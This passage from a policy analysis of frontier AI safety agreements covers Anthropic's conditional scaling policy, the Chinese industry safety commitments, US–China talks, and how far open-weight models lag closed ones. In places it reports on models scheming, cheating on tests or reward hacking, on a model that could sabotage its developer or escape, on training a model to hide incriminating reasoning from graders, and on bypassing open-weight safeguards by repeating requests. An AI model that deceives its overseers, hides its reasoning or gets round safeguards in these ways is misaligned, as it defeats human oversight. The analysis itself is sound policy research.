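The policy places some checks on how the company uses this freedom. If the company considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models, it must publish what it knows about how its competitors compare. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of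 the policy can approve it themselves.

People disagree about how much the new version changed. Holden Karnofsky, who led its development, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that it was easy to think otherwise and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A reader who had discussed the policy with Anthropic employees called the change "massive" and replied that none of them had described the policy as conditional on other companies.

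Version 2.2 did contain the exception, as Karnofsky says. But replacing a rule that has an exception with one that applies only under certain conditions matters most when a company does not know what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time. The old policy kept the safeguards in place in that situation, whereas the new one requires Anthropic to have evidence about its rivals before its commitment to delay begins. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in.

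### A participation threshold that each company judges for itself

An agreement that required developers to delay a dangerous model only once every developer of such models had shown that it could contain the risk would have a participation threshold of 100 per cent. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors has the same condition. Its commitment when it is ahead is a special case of this, because there is no nearby competitor who could fail to comply.

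The clauses in the other policies work similarly. If one careless rival is enough to release a company from a safeguard, the company is in effect requiring all its rivals to take part. None of the policies states this requirement as a number or defines who counts as a relevant rival. They also have no equivalent of entry into force, since there is no list of participants and no date on which everyone becomes bound. Two companies looking at the same industry may disagree about whether the condition is met.

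A condition that covers every rival is very hard to satisfy when each company judges for itself whether it has been met. Suppose a company has four rivals, all with strong safety measures, and an even chance of confirming this for each one separately. It will confirm all four only about 6 per cent of the time. In the other 94 per cent of cases, a company that needs positive evidence about every rival is free to go ahead, even though all four have strong measures.

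Companies with such clauses can also end up waiting for one another. Under a negotiated threshold, developers can promise first and then begin together once enough have signed. A clause like Anthropic's depends instead on what competitors can already demonstrate. If every developer adopted one and none had yet put the safeguards in place, none would have to start.

A pivotal developer has a reason to join only if it knows it is pivotal. A developer cannot easily tell from its rivals' policies whether its own restraint would lead those rivals to hold back. Most of the clauses only permit a company to relax its safeguards, so they are not a definite threat. If all ten developers in the earlier example had such clauses, a developer thinking of refusing would have to guess how many of the other nine would notice and how many of those would respond.

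### Is a lone safeguard worth having?

Anthropic's main argument for making its commitments conditional is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling *Time* that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

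This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. If someone seeking help with a biological weapon can choose among five equally capable models, blocking the request on one achieves almost nothing while the other four will answer it. A burdensome safeguard against misuse therefore makes sense mainly when nearly every developer adopts it.

Scheming is different, because a company's safeguards reduce the risk from its own models whatever its rivals do. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by losing control of a model. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 41 per cent. If one developer removes its own risk and the others do nothing, that chance falls to 34 per cent, a reduction of nearly 7 percentage points, compared with 10 points if the other four were already safe. A lone safeguard against scheming keeps about two-thirds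 of its value in this example, so a careless rival is a weak reason to drop it. The argument that a paused company would fall behind still applies, but it justifies continuing to develop models, not necessarily doing so without the safeguard.

Conditional commitments may also make companies more honest about risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the older version, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A company that can admit a serious risk without having to stop has less reason to play it down.

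But the company now has an incentive to misjudge its rivals rather than its own models. A developer that wants to go ahead no longer has to persuade itself that its model is safe, only that its lead is too small or that some competitor's safety measures are too weak. Outsiders would find it hard to dispute either judgement, because much of the evidence about competitors is private.

The most serious objection is that one careless developer can release all the others. In the ten-developer example, nine developers would do better to continue without the tenth, but if all nine invoked competitor clauses, everyone would get 0. A negotiated threshold carries the same danger, but the parties can set it at eight or nine. A company writing its own clause can also allow for one holdout, but none of the five policies above specifies how many careless rivals the company would tolerate.

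Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure themselves against one another, a company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for the rest. The first company to relax its standards may have been responding to a single outsider, but the next can cite both the outsider and the first company. If the outsider has published its model's weights, the baseline cannot go back up. Stelling and colleagues also cite the Frontier Model Forum's opposite concern, that fixed standards would put careful companies at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards.

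Zhang and colleagues quote a related concern about version 3.0 from METR's policy director. He feared that without "binary thresholds" that clearly require a company to act, there could be a "frog-boiling effect" in which risk rises gradually and no single step seems to justify stopping. A competitor clause makes this more likely, since each company can truthfully report that it is adding only a little to the risk others have already created.

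## What have Chinese developers promised, and have they done it?

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies promised to test their models, appoint safety teams and tell the public about risks. They did not promise to abandon a model that proved too dangerous. Eighteen companies have since described what they do to keep their promises, but in January 2026 the state think tank behind the commitments still treated testing those descriptions as future work.

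### The six commitments

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, launched the commitments on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, drafted them.

The signatories include most of the Chinese developers that matter for a frontier agreement, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. ByteDance took part through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine. Some signatories, such as China Mobile and the facial recognition company Megvii, are better known for other businesses. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Xiaomi were not among the first seventeen signatories.

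In China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), each company promises to:

1. appoint a leader and specialised teams for AI safety, define "realistic" risk baselines, manage risk from development through deployment, and take "appropriate" safety measures when it releases open-source models;
2. have specialists attack its models before each release or update to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and test large models for safety and reliability;
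3. protect training data from deliberate corruption, and encrypt and restrict access to business secrets and users' data;
4. monitor the hardware and software that run its models, try to break into them regularly, and have a plan for incidents;
5. publish its safety measures and its models' capabilities, limitations and risks;
6. research the risks of new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

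The companies describe this as self-regulation, subject to oversight by "all stakeholders". Like the promises made at Seoul, these have no participation threshold, no penalty for breaking them and no rule for dealing with companies that did not sign.

### How they compare with the Seoul commitments

| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Yes, for severe threats | Yes, before each release or update |
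| Safety teams | Assigned roles and enough resources | A named leader and specialised teams |
| Transparency | To the public and governments | To the public and other stakeholders |
| Data and infrastructure | Mainly protection of unreleased model weights | Two of the six commitments |
| Open-source releases | No separate rule | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Limit on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk | "Realistic" baselines |
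| If safeguards cannot keep risk within the limit | Do not develop or deploy the model | Nothing specified |
| Deadline | Publish a framework by February 2025 | None |

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds the wording so close in places that the Chinese text was probably modelled on the Seoul one. But companies that make similar promises may test for different things. The Chinese commitment on testing emphasises how well large models understand, reason and make decisions, and how they perform in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or scheming. A company could keep this promise by checking that its model gives sound medical advice, without testing whether the model deceives its developer.

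The risk baselines are the nearest equivalent to Seoul's thresholds. A company could define a baseline as the level of danger at which it stops, or as a minimum score on a content filter, and the text does not require any particular action if a model falls short.

Singer suggests that the red lines are missing for economic reasons. China wants AI to help its economy grow, and its government worries about the lasting effects of its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. Red lines might have looked like another restriction. This is plausible, but CAICT does not seem to object to thresholds in principle. Concordia AI reports that when CAICT asked signatories to explain by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk. So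 the obstacle may be getting companies to promise to stop, rather than getting them to measure danger.

### What the industry ministry's backing adds

The Chinese commitments are voluntary, but Singer argues that the industry ministry's backing gives them more weight than a company pledge normally has. Chinese industry initiatives tend to follow government priorities, and some have later become law. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline. The recommendations became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

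A signatory that expects its promise to become a legal duty therefore has a reason to comply whatever its rivals do, because it loses little by complying early. It also has a reason to keep the promise vague, because if it volunteers to stop at a certain level of danger, regulators may later write that level into regulations.

Singer also explains that China might launch its own text when an international one already exists because Chinese policy ideas last longer when officials can trace them to Chinese roots. The country therefore often starts a domestic project just before it joins an international one. For example, it published its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would follow this pattern and sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025.

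MLex (2025) reported on 7 February that MiniMax and 01.AI were the only Chinese developers to have joined Zhipu in signing the Seoul commitments. Both had already signed the Chinese commitments, as had Zhipu. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had also approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, so most of those that didn't sign probably knew they could.

### The companies' own account of what they have done

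CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, states that 22 companies had signed. By July 2025, 18 had disclosed 43 "typical practices" on a public website, covering safety teams, risk management, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans.

That response rate is better than the one for the Seoul commitments, where twelve of twenty signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. But the Chinese companies had an easier task, because a Seoul framework is supposed to explain when a company would stop. The Chinese companies disclosed an average of about 2.4 practices each, for six commitments with several parts. Some may have submitted practices that CAICT did not count as typical, and one practice could cover more than one commitment, but an average this low leaves room for large gaps.

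CAICT is also not a neutral judge, because it drafted the commitments and, in the report, thanks four signatories (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile) for their help. It does not, however, claim to have verified the disclosures. It suggests that the industry could use trial environments and work with third parties to make sure that the disclosures are true and the measures work.

### The July 2025 text and DeepSeek's absence

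On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners presented an expanded version of the commitments on behalf of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network founded that February as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) repeats the first five commitments almost word for word and adds a seventh, on international cooperation, under which participants share their experience of identifying and controlling risks.

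The sixth commitment changed most. Participants now promise to assess and prevent misuse of AI in high-risk situations, which the first version did not mention. The revised version also drops the reference to uncontrollable elements in agents and robots. These changes improve the commitment on misuse but weaken it on scheming, because the deleted phrase was the closest the commitments came to mentioning the possibility that a model might act against its developer's wishes.

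AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from this second round. If DeepSeek had signed in December and refused in July, that would be a bad sign for any agreement that needed its participation. But a critic of the article objected that companies had not yet had a chance to sign the new text, which was a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they carried out the original commitments.

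The document supports the first part of this objection, since it lists no signatories and presents the promises as coming from the association's members. According to Concordia AI, the founding members were universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks. None was a commercial developer. CAICT added that it would work with the companies that had signed, using disclosure and testing to put the framework into practice. Because nobody published a list of signatories, the absence of DeepSeek's name is weak evidence that the company has backed out.

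State-backed researchers have gone further than the companies. At the same conference, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out a detailed process for monitoring and managing severe risks. They then used it to evaluate Chinese and foreign models. According to AI Frontiers, this work covers dangers that Chinese evaluators had largely neglected, such as strategic deception and help with chemical or biological weapons. The association's founding document also calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Chinese institutions have therefore discussed the missing element, but a laboratory's framework does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

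CAICT also followed up the line on open-source models by launching an Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models with the United Nations' industrial development agency, the British Standards Institution and Ant Group, according to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). Such work matters more in China than elsewhere because so many Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

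### Evidence from 2026

At the end of 2025, the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had still not published the frameworks they had promised. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited five developers, all American, with publishing and updating fuller frameworks, but criticized even those frameworks for having "weak teeth".

According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from September and October 2026, Zhipu staged the release of GLM-5.3, ByteDance set up a new safety department, Moonshot limited offensive hacking with Kimi, and DeepSeek took measures against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. These steps are relevant to the promises on safety teams and pre-release risk management. But ByteDance's department appeared almost two years after its subsidiary had promised a specialised team,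 and Moonshot was not an original signatory. It's also hard to tell how much of this the commitments caused, because companies whose models are becoming more dangerous may take precautions anyway.

Independent measurements are less encouraging. In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models its risk monitoring platform tests, but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The platform tests how models behave, not whether any company has kept a particular promise. Still, the results suggest that danger can rise even when developers have made promises about teams and documents.

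CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, noted in September 2026 that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie had both publicly discussed artificial general intelligence, emphasising safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

### How China responded to calls for pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier developers to do this.

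Chinese developers showed little interest in American companies' call for a slowdown. NDTV Profit, citing *Nikkei Asia*, reported in October that they had released 16 models in a single month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An engineer on DeepSeek's V4.1 models dismissed the proposal because he doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI would keep advanced AI cheap and openly available. Some observers in China also questioned why the American companies wanted a slowdown.

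The number of releases is weak evidence of how developers responded to Amodei's appeal. Companies plan releases months ahead, so most of these models must have been nearly ready when he made it. Many of the sixteen releases may also be small updates, and pacing concerns how fast frontier capabilities grow rather than how many products companies release. One engineer's comments also don't establish DeepSeek's position.

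His objection still deserves an answer, because it concerns the terms of an agreement as well as how much developers would give up by joining. Chinese developers have won users by publishing weights that anyone can download and run cheaply. If pacing came with restrictions on open weights, or preserved the lead of companies that sell access to closed models, a Chinese developer could lose its main commercial advantage by joining. In the ten-developer example, every participant gives up the same 3.5. Here some would give up more than others, and they already distrust those proposing the agreement. Relations had been bad since February, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly training on its models' answers.

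Chinese officials have spoken more favorably of restraint in general. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He said China would not engage in reckless international competition, and compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. On 1 June 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, welcomed cooperation with the United States on AI, but Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) described the welcome as conditional. Both statements came before Amodei's appeal, so neither is a reply to it.

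Some Chinese experts also doubt that the United States is in a position to ask. China already has a system of rules involving several agencies, while the United States has no basic federal framework for AI. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that these experts wonder why the Americans keep presenting themselves as leaders on safety, and that others think Washington should first strengthen regulation at home. An American commitment based only on voluntary company promises would do little to satisfy them.

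### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024 but made no meaningful progress. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

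Talks resumed after President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, officials discussed AI during trade consultations, in exchanges that China Daily described as candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

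US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the aims before travelling to Shenzhen for the leaders' next meeting. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and creating a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own session. In Shenzhen, Trump also said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

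None of this binds a developer. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the governments to put pacing on the agenda, but Bessent's list did not include it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders can create only "a channel rather than a process" unless they also have agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. Sharing test methods could still help, because two countries cannot compare their developers' safety without some agreement on how to measure it.

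### Could two separate texts work as one agreement?

The twenty Seoul signatories and the first seventeen Chinese signatories add up to 34 companies, because three signed both texts. Singer observes that most developers of powerful models have signed at least one. The texts are separate, though, so these companies are not all participants in a single agreement.

Game theory gives some support to parallel agreements. Suppose that five of the ten developers in the earlier example work in one country and five in another, and each can sign only its own country's agreement. Both agreements require the same safety practice. Each developer that adopts it bears a burden of 3.5 and gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 1. Neither agreement has a participation threshold, and the signatories in each country decide together whether to adopt the practice.

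Four developers then sign in each country, and each of the eight gets 4.5. If one leaves, the other three in its country would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop. The one that left gets 4 from the adopters abroad, down from 4.5. The fifth developer in each country gets 8 and stays out. Eight of the ten adopt the practice, compared with four under a single agreement without a threshold.

The result depends on how the developers are divided. If seven work in one country and three in the other, the three would each lose 0.5 by adopting a text of their own, even if all three adopted it. Only four developers adopt, as under a single agreement. The three would sign if neither text took effect until all ten developers had joined, since each would then get 6.5 instead of 0. Each text would need a clause referring to the other, and the developers would have to believe that the rest would abandon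 both texts if one refused.

Unlike the texts in the example, the real ones have different requirements. A company that has signed only the Chinese text has not promised to stop when a model is too dangerous, so it cannot count towards a threshold for that promise. CAICT itself obscures this difference by describing the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, without mentioning the promise to abandon a model. Neither text has a rule against showing graders a model's written reasoning, so even the three companies that signed both have made no promise about that.

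### What mutual recognition would require

Under mutual recognition, each side would accept the other's signatories as participants without asking them to sign its own text. Members of the Montreal Protocol did something similar when they exempted Colombia from trade restrictions because its data showed it was complying. They could do this because everyone measured the same chemicals against the same limits.

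For AI, the two sides would first have to choose obligations that both texts contain. They could start now with red-teaming before release, public reports on a model's limitations, and a named person responsible for safety. These obligations are modest, but a Chinese and an American developer have already promised all three in similar words. A promise to stop at a certain level of danger, or to keep graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, would need matching amendments to both texts.

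They would also need comparable tests. CAICT writes that developers have not agreed on methods, data or measures for safety testing, so results from different organisations are hard to compare. Its own benchmark has more than a million test items, but it originally covered forbidden content, data security and social ethics, and added frontier risks only in a 2025 revision. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 proposes shared platforms for "mutually recognized" safety testing, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. This has some practical basis, since Shanghai AI Lab ran its evaluations with software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

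American and Chinese developers have little reason to trust each other's claims of compliance, because CAICT has not verified the disclosures it collected and American companies write and revise their own frameworks. An organisation in a third country could test models from both. CAICT cites a precedent in Singapore, where the AI Verify Foundation had companies from several countries test their AI systems under one framework and published a report on the results. Testing a finished model can reveal dangerous capabilities, but it would not show whether graders had read the model's reasoning during training. To check that, an inspector would need training records, which are much more sensitive.

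Finally, the two sides would need a common list of participants, including companies such as Moonshot and Xiaomi if their models were capable enough to matter, whichever text they had signed. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI would be natural candidates for a first trial because they have accepted both sets of commitments. Each could prepare one disclosure that met both sets of requirements, including the risk thresholds that all three have yet to provide under the Seoul text.

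## How much harm can one developer outside the agreement do?

A developer outside the agreement can take customers from its members, lose control of a dangerous model it has built, or publish model weights from which others can remove the safeguards. Measures against scheming make the members' own models safer even if outsiders don't adopt them, but safeguards against misuse are more fragile because an attacker needs only one capable model without them. By recent estimates, the leading open-weight models are roughly three to seven months behind the closed ones, so an agreement that halved its members' speed could eliminate their lead in about a year.

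### Taking customers

A safety practice works just as well when its adopters lose customers to outsiders, but the lost business makes it more costly, and members may quit. In the ten-developer example, a group of four gains 0.5 each by adopting the practice while six stay out. If each outsider also takes business worth 0.5 from each member, the four have a net loss of 2.5 each and would abandon the practice. A group would need at least six members to gain by continuing. In a group of nine, the single outsider reduces each member's gain only from 5.5 to 5, so members have little reason to quit.

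Open-weight developers can already compete for this business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Such models also tend to be cheaper. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute compared costs on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, so actual costs may differ.

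Customers who pay two and a half times as much for Opus are presumably not choosing on price alone. A practice that added 10 per cent to its price might therefore drive few of them away, but one that delayed new models could drive away more if they are paying for capability.

Members may also drop a practice if a rival overtakes them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), randomly paired players acted as rival companies for ten rounds on average. They could develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever made the most progress by the end won. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development. Members that are still months ahead of the outsider do not yet face that pressure.

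### Building a dangerous model

Suppose the outsider has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe by losing control of a model. Preventing a catastrophe at a member company makes a difference only if the outsider doesn't cause one anyway, and the probability that it doesn't is 1 − *q*. The members' practice therefore keeps a share 1 − *q* of the value it would have if the outsider were safe. That share is 90 per cent if *q* is 10 per cent, and still half if *q* is 50 per cent.

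If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 65 per cent. If nine of them eliminate their own risk, it falls to 10 per cent. Recruiting the tenth would still be very valuable, but the other nine have no reason to wait for it to join before they act.

This calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that the practice eliminates a member's risk, which overstates the effect of a rule on written reasoning. It also assumes that the agreement doesn't make the outsider more dangerous, but an outsider that wins customers from members can spend the extra revenue on a larger model.

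*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models a race in which every developer's research adds to a common risk of disaster. It assumes that new capabilities create risk only after a delay, when the developer deploys them. This assumption fits misuse better than scheming, because a scheming model could sabotage its developer's work or escape before any customer has access to it.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) provides some evidence of how a likely outsider's model behaves. It reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks and, in separate tests, violated its instructions, though cheating on a test is not the same as scheming. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, so members need the practice too. GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, signed both the Seoul and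 the Chinese commitments, but a company that signed the existing texts can still stay outside a stricter agreement.

### Publishing the weights

A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use its model, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

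*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. But according to The Decoder, British and American government institutes found much the same in another open-weight model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or offensive cyber operations.

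Members' safeguards against misuse therefore work only until a comparable model without them appears, though that delay can still be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 was released with similar abilities. Lawfare had argued in June that progress in open-weight models made the debate over Mythos moot. The vulnerabilities found suggest that restricting access helped, but the benefit lasted less than half a year.

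A head start also helps only if people use it to install the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

People are less likely to deliberately undo a practice against scheming than to remove a model's refusals. Someone planning a cyberattack wants the refusals gone, but hardly anyone wants a model that deceives its own user. People could still undo the practice by accident when they train a published model for some other purpose.

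The greater danger is that the outsider publishes the weights of a model that already schemes. Copies would run on machines that nobody monitors, and the developer could not recall them. Users can read the model's reasoning, but that helps less if the outsider's graders have taught it to omit incriminating thoughts. Publication therefore raises *q*, the chance that the outsider's model causes a catastrophe.

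| What the outsider does | Members' practice against scheming | Members' safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Takes customers | Works as well as before, but costs more | Work as well as before, but cost more |
| Builds a dangerous model and keeps it private | Keeps a share 1 − *q* of its value | Lose value if attackers can get access to the outsider's model |
| Publishes the weights | Keeps a share 1 − *q*, but *q* is higher | Keep most of their value only until a comparable open model appears |

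### How far behind are the likely outsiders?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly from the institute's October 2025 estimate of around three months.

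AISI's July estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this longer lag as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Its internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

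Newer estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones differ by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. On general capability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that the leading open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

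| Published | Estimate from | Capability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | About 3 months |

The figures also depend on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew to 93 days because 29 more days passed without a better open model. Four months is a reasonable middle figure for general capability, but it is probably too short for cyber capabilities.

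Interconnects, a newsletter, calls such comparisons incomplete because they use simple, standard test setups instead of the software that developers train their models to work with. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the members' real lead could be longer than the public one. None of these tests measures how well a model can scheme. AISI's long attack simulation comes closest, since it requires sustained work without human help, and it showed a longer lag than the short tasks.

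A company with a leading closed model could also refuse to join. If it matched the members' best models, the members would have no lead. Open-weight developers are not always outsiders, since Amazon publishes weights and signed the Seoul commitments.

### How long would members stay ahead?

Suppose the agreement slows members by a share *s*, and an outsider that starts four months behind continues at the old speed. For every month of progress the outsider makes, members make only 1 − *s*. The gap shrinks by *s* months each month, so the outsider catches up after

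4 / *s* months.

The same formula works for other starting gaps, such as nine months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that Chinese models might fall that far behind.

| Outsider's starting lag | Members slow by 10% | Members slow by 25% | Members slow by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 40 months | 16 months | 8 months |
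| 7 months | 70 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| 9 months | 90 months | 36 months | 18 months |

Drafters can also start from how long they want the agreement to last. If members have a four-month lead and want to stay ahead for two years, they can slow down by at most a sixth.

Some practices would delay each model without slowing the progress from one model to the next. If keeping graders away from written reasoning delayed every model by one month, the outsider's lag would shrink from four months to three and stay there. An agreement on such practices could last indefinitely, whereas pacing uses up the lead.

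### What if the outsider copies the leaders?

The calculation changes if the outsider depends on copying the members for its progress, commonly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. An outsider that only repeats what members did four months earlier slows down when the members slow down. It can catch up only if they stop altogether, and it cannot overtake them.

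Most outsiders probably combine copying with their own research. If a share *c* of the outsider's progress comes from copying, and that part slows as much as the members do, it catches up after

4 / (*s* × (1 − *c*)) months.

With members slowed by 25 per cent, an outsider needs 16 months if it copies nothing, 32 if half its progress comes from copying, and 80 if four-fifths does.

Copying has an even larger effect on when the outsider builds something dangerous. Suppose members would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months at normal speed, and the outsider in 16. If the members halve their speed, they reach it in 24 months. An independent outsider still reaches it in 16, so the agreement only changes who gets there first. An outsider that only copies the members reaches it in 28 months, four months after they do and a year later than it would have without the agreement.

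*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading country and a follower, also finds that the follower catches up faster if it relies little on knowledge spreading from the leader. In every version of the model that leaves any time to respond, that time is shorter two years into an agreement than at the start.

It is uncertain how much the likely outsiders copy. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, claims that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but cannot make them equal. Tom's Hardware reports that several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. It also reports that closed developers have strengthened their defences against copying, and that Zhipu allegedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If the lag grows towards nine months, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase came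 from stronger defences and how much from limited access to chips.

### A race in which the leader may pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, examines when it would be in a leading state's interest to restrain itself even if it expects its rival not to. In its model, two states are trying to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. There is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both states if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused.

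The model has four parameters:

- the capability gap, which determines how likely the leader is to win if both states make the same choice;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, relative to the value of winning safely;
- technological uncertainty, which makes the outcome depend less on who is ahead or who races.

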